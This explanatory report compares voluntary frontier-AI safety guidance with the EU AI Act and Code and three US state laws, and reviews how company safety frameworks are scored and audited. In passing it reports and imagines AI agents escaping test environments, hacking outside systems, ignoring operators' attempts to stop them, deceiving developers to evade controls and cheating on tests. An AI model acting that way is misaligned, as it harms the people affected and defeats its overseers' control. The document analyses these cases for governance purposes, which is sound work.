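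Switching off a model in training costs the company money, but withdrawing one that customers depend on can itself cause harm. If the example company turned off its model during clinic hours, the clinics' assistants would stop in the middle of conversations with patients. The guidance on retiring systems under Govern 1.7 covers other products that depend on the model, moving users to a replacement, records that investigators may need, and users' emotional attachment.

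The company can prepare to withdraw a model by keeping the previous one available and asking customers in critical services to test their products with it every few months. It should also decide who can order a withdrawal without waiting for a board meeting. Managers will find it much easier to give that order if customers can switch to the older model within an hour.

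## How the voluntary guidance compares with legal duties

No law requires a company to follow the Berkeley Profile. If the example company trained its model in one ninefold step, or had no plan for withdrawing it, it could not be fined just for going against the Profile's advice. The EU, California, New York and Illinois can impose fines, but their laws cover fewer harms than the voluntary guidance does. The state laws mostly specify what a developer must document, publish and report, and let the developer choose its safety measures.

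The table compares the two for a large developer that has signed the EU Code.

| Stage | Berkeley Profile and NIST | EU AI Act and Code | State laws | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Identify uses and misuses, set risk thresholds, decide whether to start | Notify the Commission and finalise a safety framework | Publish a safety framework (Illinois from 2028) and file ownership details in New York and Illinois | Fines for missing documents |
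| Training and internal use | Increase compute gradually, contain agents, stop if catastrophic risks are present | Assess and reduce systemic risk, protect the weights | Follow the framework and send regular summaries of internal-use risk | Clear in the states, disputed in the EU |
| Release | Decide again whether to proceed, and start with limited access | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and send a Model Report | Publish a transparency report | No law requires official permission to release |
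| After release | Monitor, respond to new risks, prepare for withdrawal | Report serious incidents and update the Model Report | Report critical safety incidents, and in Illinois undergo yearly audits from 2028 | Fines, and in the EU possible withdrawal of the model |

### Duties under the EU AI Act and Code

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four main duties. It must evaluate the model, including by testing it as an attacker would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these duties into ten commitments. Commitments 7 to 10 cover reports to the authorities, responsibility within the company, incidents, and records.

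Under Commitment 7, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report contains the reasons for going ahead, the principles the model should follow, all test results relevant to systemic risk, any available reports from outside testers, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. It also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work. The AI Office would therefore hear in advance if the example company planned to have its model design a successor.

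The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the company from showing only flattering examples, but five samples can miss rare behaviour. If the model cheats in 1 percent of its attempts at a test, five samples have only about a 5 percent chance of including an instance of cheating (1 − 0.99^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must add any record of the model's behaviour that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

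The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. A signatory may redact the Model Report it sends to the Office only where national security law requires redaction. It has to publish a summary of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company could argue that it needn't publish anything, whereas the state laws require it to publish.

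Commitment 8 resembles the three lines of defence that Barrett and colleagues suggest, but defines the roles more precisely. A board committee oversees the work. The heads of research and product manage the risks that their departments create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or product development. An audit function reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate. A company that follows this pattern satisfies the measure on responsibilities, though it may choose another structure. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing capacity.

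Commitment 9 sets deadlines for incident reports, and signatories keep the related records for at least five years. Under Commitment 10, they keep a detailed description of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, long enough for an investigator to study it years after the company withdrew it.

### Duties under the three state laws

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, these include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The example company could probably satisfy the item on outside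 assessors by explaining that it uses them only for biological risks.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model, covering basic facts such as intended uses, languages and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the nature of the redactions and keeps the original for five years.

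A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably be violating its own framework, which must cover internal use.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the example company's chief executive told a journalist that nobody could use the model to attack a hospital, when the company's tests had shown otherwise, California's attorney general could sue the company.

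New York's law follows California's closely. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. It sends its reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contact people, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the law could become stricter without a new vote by the legislature. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts.

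The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the unredacted documents, but may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

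The Act requires the auditor to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with its requirements on frameworks and reports, and to assess the developer's internal controls. This is narrower than Mondaq's description of the audits as examining model risks and mitigations. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass if it followed them and completed the required paperwork.

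The Act postpones only the framework and audit requirements to 2028, so the requirements for transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk appear to take effect on 1 January 2027 with the rest of the law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties similar to the EU's on developers of AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet some further conditions. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the whole lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far less than the EU's, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

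### Incident deadlines and penalties

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
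| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

All three states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A death has a longer deadline than a breach, probably because a breach can spread while the company is still investigating it.

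Suppose the example company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 November 2027 that an agent built on its model has ignored its operator's attempts to stop it and wrecked equipment at a Spanish electricity company, injuring two engineers. If people are still in danger, the company must tell an authority that can act by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It must send a first report to the AI Office by Wednesday, and report the incident to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 16 November. The state laws apply to an accident in Spain because they cover critical safety incidents involving the developer's frontier models without limiting them by location. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send the AI Office a further report at least every four weeks. If the company resolves it on 15 December, the final report is due by 13 February 2028.

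The state deadlines would probably not apply if nobody had been hurt. State law defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

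This definition is too narrow to give states early warning of weight theft. If a spy copied the example model's weights, the company would have to tell the AI Office within five days, but would not have to tell any of the three states until somebody was killed or injured. By then the thief might have had the model for a year. To get an early warning, a state would need to require companies to report the theft itself.

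The fines also differ greatly in size. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the EU's limit for these duties is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Press reports of fines up to 7 percent refer to other violations of the AI Act. For the example company, 3 percent is $60 million. A $1 million fine in California equals a little over four hours of the company's revenue, and is less than the cost of leaving its training chips idle for half a day. A manager who compared only the fine with the cost of idle chips would keep training. Fines for several violations could add up, though, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would worry customers and investors more than the fine.

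Only large frontier developers face penalties for failing to file reports or follow their frameworks. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the three laws set no fine if it doesn't.

### What the example company must file

In this example, the company signs the EU Code and settles its plans on 2 November 2026. It starts the main training run on 4 January 2027, begins internal use in April, and releases the model on 1 July.

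| When | What | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 16 November 2026 | Notification with the estimate of training compute | European Commission |
| By 14 December 2026 | Final safety framework, with full access within five business days | EU AI Office |
| By 4 January 2027 | Published safety framework | The company's website, for California and New York |
| Before it develops, deploys or operates the model in either state | Disclosure statement | New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
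| Every three months once internal use begins | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | California's Office of Emergency Services, and the New York and Illinois agencies |
| By 1 July 2027 | Transparency report | The company's website |
| By 1 July 2027 | Model Report | EU AI Office |
| By 1 January 2028 | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | EU AI Office |
| From 1 January 2028 | Published safety framework for Illinois | The company's website |
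| During 2028 | First independent audit, with the report published within 30 days of receipt | The company's website, the Illinois agency and the state's attorney general |

The table leaves out the AI Act's duties on copyright, training data and technical documentation, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

If the Model Report isn't ready on 1 July, the company can send it up to 15 business days later, by 22 July, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without delay, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The remaining details can wait for the full report.

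A company that trains its model outside New York and Illinois might not need to file a disclosure statement in either state until it releases the model. Filing before training is safer, because the word "develop" could include work by a few engineers in a Chicago office. Both states can charge $1,000 for each day a required statement is missing.

The states also differ on how often the company must send its internal-use summaries. In California, the company can set another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to the change. Officials in those two states could therefore refuse a request for yearly summaries, but this provision wouldn't let them impose monthly ones during a risky period.

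Most of these documents draw on the same material, so a company can write one detailed framework and adapt it. Mondaq reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its May 2026 compliance document, was designed to align with all three states' requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws together create a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

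### Whether the AI Act applies before release

How far the AI Act applies during training and testing is disputed. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* quotes, excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before companies place them on the market or put them into service. But the Code seems to imply that the Act does apply in this period. Its signatories accept that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, "including during development that occurs before and after" the model reaches the market. Under Measure 4.2, they will "only proceed with the development" of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable.

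On a narrow reading, the exclusion means that a company has no duties under the Act for a model it is still testing. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act, so an incident in a test environment could escape regulation. The Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so it can't create duties that the Act excludes. A signatory that ignored the Code during testing would break its commitment to follow the Code, but might not break the law.

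On a broad reading, the exclusion protects research but doesn't exempt a company from managing the risks of a model that it intends to sell. Recitals 114 and 115 of the Act support this reading because, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes, they call for risk assessment and cybersecurity along the entire lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines date the start of the lifecycle to "the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The lifecycle of the example company's model would therefore begin on 4 January 2027, six months before release. The Act also requires companies to notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, which suggests that the period before release also concerns the Commission.

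Both sides can cite Recital 97. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant obligations, but also that the definition should not cover models used for research and development before they are placed on the market.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Apollo Research reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so it would end when staff began using the model for their daily work. But it also acknowledges a counterargument. For general-purpose models, the Act's main provision on scope mentions placing on the market but not putting into service, so purely internal use might never bring a model under the Act.

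The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that a model generally counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, but only if the model does not present systemic risk. The example company couldn't use that exception. The Commission's 2025 guidelines put more weight on whether the internal use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. Neither document is binding.

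The broad reading is more convincing for a model that the company later releases, because a company can't fulfil a duty to assess a model's risks before release if that duty starts on the day of release. The narrow reading is stronger for an experimental model that nobody uses for ordinary work and that the company later deletes. The law is unclear for models that a company uses internally for months without deciding whether to sell them. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that this kind of ambiguity about scope can let internal systems escape regulation, and they consider the EU Code "decisive" for whether a signatory's internal models face oversight.

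Suppose that in May 2027, during a hacking test, the example company's agent breaks into the server of a German online shop. On the narrow reading, the AI Act doesn't apply, but on the broad reading, the company has had duties since January, and the escape may show that it neglected them. As a signatory, the company should report the breach to the AI Office within five days, without first resolving which reading is correct. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In the three US states, the company probably has nothing to report unless somebody was injured or the model deceived the company.

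### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission now has to decide how to treat real incidents of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw and then compromised systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents. KultureGeek reports that a faulty set-up at Irregular, a testing partner, had given Anthropic's Claude model real internet access, and that Claude got into the systems of three organisations, partly through weak passwords. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public.

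In October, the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described this as the start of an investigation, but the Commission hadn't opened formal proceedings. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the answers arrived on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since.

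Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission hasn't found that either company broke the law.

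A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This argument is hard to defend because placing a model on the market normally means supplying it to others as part of a business, which a company doesn't do when its model escapes. Under the official's approach, the duty to prevent an escape would also start only after the escape.

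Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument fits the lifecycle language better because the alleged failure came before the escape. It would be strongest if the companies later sold the models involved or already had versions of them on the market. Timing could also be an issue, because the duties have applied since August 2025 but both companies disclosed their incidents just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

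Both companies have signed the Code, so the Commission can compare what they did with what they promised. If it fines either of them, the EU's Court of Justice could get its first chance to decide what the research exclusion covers.

### How voluntary text gains legal force

In all three states, a company's safety framework is no longer entirely voluntary once it serves as the framework the law requires. The developer must follow it, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't, without having to show that anyone was harmed.

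Suppose the example company's framework states that if a model solves more than 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the company will stop training until it has stronger protection for the weights. Its intermediate model solves 60 percent, and the company keeps training without that protection. It has broken its own framework, and California could seek up to $1 million in penalties. If the framework had promised only to "consider further safeguards as appropriate", a court would struggle to find a violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, although Barrett and colleagues and Campos and colleagues recommend the opposite.

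A company can also change its framework, but under SB 53 it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The example company could raise its limit to 70 percent, continue training the next day and explain the change nearly a month later. The justification would still be useful to critics, and the company would have to avoid misleading statements in it. But the law enforces the current version of the framework, so it wouldn't prevent a company from withdrawing a promise to pause.

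A company could also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI, for example, has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce the first as part of the second. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, since it covers what a developer says in any document about its management of catastrophic risk.

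Signing the EU Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties, which are the same for every provider of a model with systemic risk. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance by other adequate means. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory has breached the Act. A signatory that missed the Code's five-day reporting deadline wouldn't automatically violate the Act, but would find it hard to argue that it had reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

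The state laws also give general standards a small role by requiring a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The AI RMF and ISO 31000 clearly belong in that description. The Berkeley Profile might also belong if the industry accepted it as best practice. The company only has to explain its approach, so it could mention the AI RMF briefly and adopt little of it.

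Voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable through state rules on incident reporting. All three states allow officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for their own reporting rules if it is at least about as strict. In Illinois, the federal document must also require equivalent outside audits. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state law. The October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies would need reporting standards as strict as the state's to qualify.

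### Where the guidance goes further

Voluntary guidance goes furthest beyond US law on when developers should stop work. NIST advises halting work when catastrophic risks are present. None of the state laws has an equivalent provision or sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. New York's legislature had included a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment replaced that version of the law.

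As a result, the example company could estimate a 10 percent chance that its model would cause a catastrophe, publish that estimate, and release the model without violating SB 53, if its framework allowed the release. It might still face lawsuits under ordinary liability law, which the statute leaves intact. The EU's approach is closer to the guidance, because signatories of the Code promise not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

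The guidance also covers more kinds of harm than SB 53, such as bias in recruitment products, dependence among lonely users and the loss of entry-level jobs. Discrimination law may deal with employers who use the recruitment products, but it doesn't require the model's developer to look in advance for a fault that the products share.

Another difference is that only the guidance addresses the catastrophic risks of smaller models like the university's. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, whatever the size of the model.

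NIST and its partner agencies also want developers to respond to control incidents that harm nobody and to learn from near misses. The EU Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they review their risk assessments. State law does not require a report when a firewall stops an agent just in time.

### Where the law goes further

The laws set exact deadlines. NIST's October practices also call for notifying victims but set no deadline, so a company can't be late. A 72-hour limit also forces a company to prepare by deciding before an emergency who is allowed to contact the state.

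Only a law can give employees enforceable protection. In California, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Suppose the example company dismisses a biosecurity tester who told the attorney general that the company had ignored her results. If she shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can award her lawyers' fees.

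Large developers in California and Illinois must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. If a report accuses a director, that director isn't shown it.

The weakness of both statutes is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Mondaq's summary of the Illinois law describes the protection as extending to contractors and affiliates, but the Act's definition mentions only employees. A salesperson who noticed that a customer was building a weapon would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. New York's RAISE Act adds no protection of its own. The EU Code treats retaliation as a sign of a poor risk culture, and the EU's whistleblower directive applies alongside it.

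Legal duties also bring in outsiders whom the company can't simply dismiss. The auditor in Illinois must see unredacted documents, and the AI Office gets test results that the public doesn't. California's law provides for less outside scrutiny. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Those means are weaker than the description suggests, because the state receives summaries that the company has written itself and SB 53 requires no audit. The report acknowledges that California will need stronger means of evaluation and more information about serious incidents, and that it must still decide how to deal with AI that fully automates AI research.

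### Proposals that are not law

According to Mondaq, federal AI legislation is unlikely in the near term. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would go much further than any state law. Developers would have to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The example company has no such duty unless Congress passes the bill.

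In 2026, President Trump established a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency set the training compute threshold for inclusion. An executive order from December 2025 directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such an order doesn't repeal SB 53, but the statute doesn't apply where valid federal law preempts it, so a federal standard could remove duties that the example company has today.

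California's own definitions could change too, but the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations have no effect until the legislature amends the law.

Some developers would rather agree on limits among themselves. Amodei, for example, has proposed that the leading companies coordinate their safety standards and the pace of development. Huijts warns that such an agreement could violate EU competition law if it restricted innovation or put new competitors at a disadvantage. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible, provided they don't obstruct market entry or expansion. An agreement to share methods for testing biological risks would therefore be much easier to defend than an agreement not to release stronger models before a set date.

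## Checking whether a developer has followed a framework

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy access to the example company's model and needs to know whether the company follows the frameworks it cites. The group can read the published safety framework and the transparency report, but not the full test logs, the risks the company decided to leave out, or the record of the meeting where the company approved the release. Most researchers who assess AI companies have the same problem.

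### Testing the Berkeley Profile on existing models

Barrett and colleagues tested their guidance on existing foundation models, using public information. For version 1.1 of the Profile, they repeated this "retrospective test use" on new models and published the results as a separate document.

An outsider can check some parts of the Profile this way much more easily than others. Developers commonly publish pre-release test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model, so a reader can usually find out whether red teaming took place. But there is normally no public record of the decision to proceed under Manage 1.1. If the example company trained an intermediate model to avoid a ninefold jump in compute but never announced that model, an outsider would wrongly record a gap.

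A retrospective test is therefore good evidence of whether people can use the guidance and of what developers disclose, but weaker evidence of what developers do. The testers also wrote the guidance, so they know what each step means. A better trial would give the Profile and the same public documents to two teams that did not help write the Profile, and compare their answers.

Developers could make such tests more informative by following the Profile's advice on records. Barrett and colleagues recommend documenting how the company considered possible safeguards, which options it had, and why it chose as it did. They recommend publishing much of this in system cards, though a company can leave out details such as security weaknesses, especially if auditors or other suitable parties can see them.

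### Scoring what companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI, gives the most detailed scores for company safety frameworks. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 percent (the framework doesn't mention the subject) to 100 percent. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

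Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent.

| Area | Highest company score | Median | Best provisions combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
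| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 90 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second, while another scored 10 and 70 percent. Their averages would be 50 and 40 percent, but a company that copied the better provision for each criterion would score 80 percent.

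By this measure, a typical company could triple its score by adopting practices that other companies already use. It would gain the most in governance. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent for its management risk committee, while nine other companies scored zero. Copying would do less to fix risk analysis, where even the best existing provisions combined score only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have been slow to adopt known governance practices, whereas good methods for analysing these risks may not exist yet.

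Some subjects are almost missing from the frameworks:

- Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10 percent.
- All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and none stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

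If the transparency report describes an outside test, the hospital group should ask whether the company could edit or withhold the results.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark. A score of 34 percent means that a document is far from that benchmark. It isn't equivalent to a school mark of 34 percent, and it doesn't mean that the company prevents 34 percent of possible harm.

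The scores also measure only what companies promise in their documents. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card (a report similar to a system card). Conversely, a careful company that publishes little will get a low score. A company can also earn credit for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold too high for any model to reach.

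SaferAI has a stake in the scoring criteria, which follow the framework of Campos and colleagues. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both papers. A company that managed risk well by another method could lose points. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the results.

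Sixteen of the 65 highest scores came only from companies outside the five with the most capable models. The leading developers may be able to learn from these companies. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with weaker models may face less pressure to carry out what it promises, which makes an ambitious document easier to publish.

In a separate 2025 study, Lily Stelling and other researchers mapped company practices to the measures in the EU Code. The mapping can help answer the objection that a measure is impractical, because it shows where companies already describe something similar, but it can't establish that a company complies with the measure. If the Code calls for an independent evaluation and a company mentions "external experts", somebody still has to find out who they were and what they were allowed to see.

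### Comparing versions of a promise

Stelling and colleagues had the chance to compare two versions of a framework when xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the study.

In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised to have outside red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller copies of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations to a statement that it may do so.

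Google DeepMind's revised framework is vaguer than the earlier one in two respects, though it also extends to harmful manipulation. The earlier version set a threshold at AI that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The revision refers to acceleration "from historical rates" without giving a number, and it replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

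xAI's February draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds. In August, xAI published the final framework without them. This order of events raises the suspicion that xAI removed the thresholds because of the results, but it doesn't prove it, and the February document was only a draft. xAI could have avoided the suspicion by publishing its reasons with the change.

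Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause, which lets outsiders judge whether the company learned something or just found the old rule inconvenient. The change also makes the study by Stelling and colleagues out of date, because they scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise.

### Grading conduct from public evidence

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the US government, most of them in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

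The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had no protection, needed little, or said nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Some signatories also did little model development. The hospital group would learn more by asking for an independent security report under a confidentiality agreement.

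The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The indicators had no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the experts' grades.

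| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. None had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the reviewers considered, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

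The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

The Index covers actual tests, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers, which scores for frameworks leave out. But the Future of Life Institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and it can't judge how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. Its grades also depend on views about policy. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire.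 For a buyer who cares about risk management, the separate grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant than the overall grade.

The Index is not independent of the SaferAI study, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own reviewers assigned the grades. Those reviewers still placed Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The companies had updated their documents between the two assessments, and a one-point difference is too small to support a ranking.

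### Access to the company's own records

To learn what a company does, an assessor has to talk to its staff and see material that it doesn't publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

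Most outside evaluators were far from this at the end of 2025. They usually had the same access as an ordinary customer and assessed a model once, under a confidential contract. The developer could influence when they worked, what they examined and what they published. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. A later example is METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Researchers with deep access tested how OpenAI monitored its own agents and found gaps.

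A review like that can show that a safeguard described in a document doesn't work or doesn't exist. But we learn little about companies that don't allow outside reviews, and they may have the most to hide. Illinois's yearly audits should reduce this problem from 2028.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds. If an auditor examined the example model in July and the company first let it send emails in September, the hospital group shouldn't rely on the July findings about what the model could do to an outsider.

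The group should also find out who paid for the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them could hardly avoid depending on a few large clients. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits, but this warning goes against that interest.

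### Whether compliance reduces harm

No published study appears to link following a framework to fewer or smaller harms. Bengio and colleagues describe the effectiveness of company frameworks as uncertain and consider it too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect risk management or actual harm. Outside checks of compliance are still limited, partly because most frameworks are new, little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

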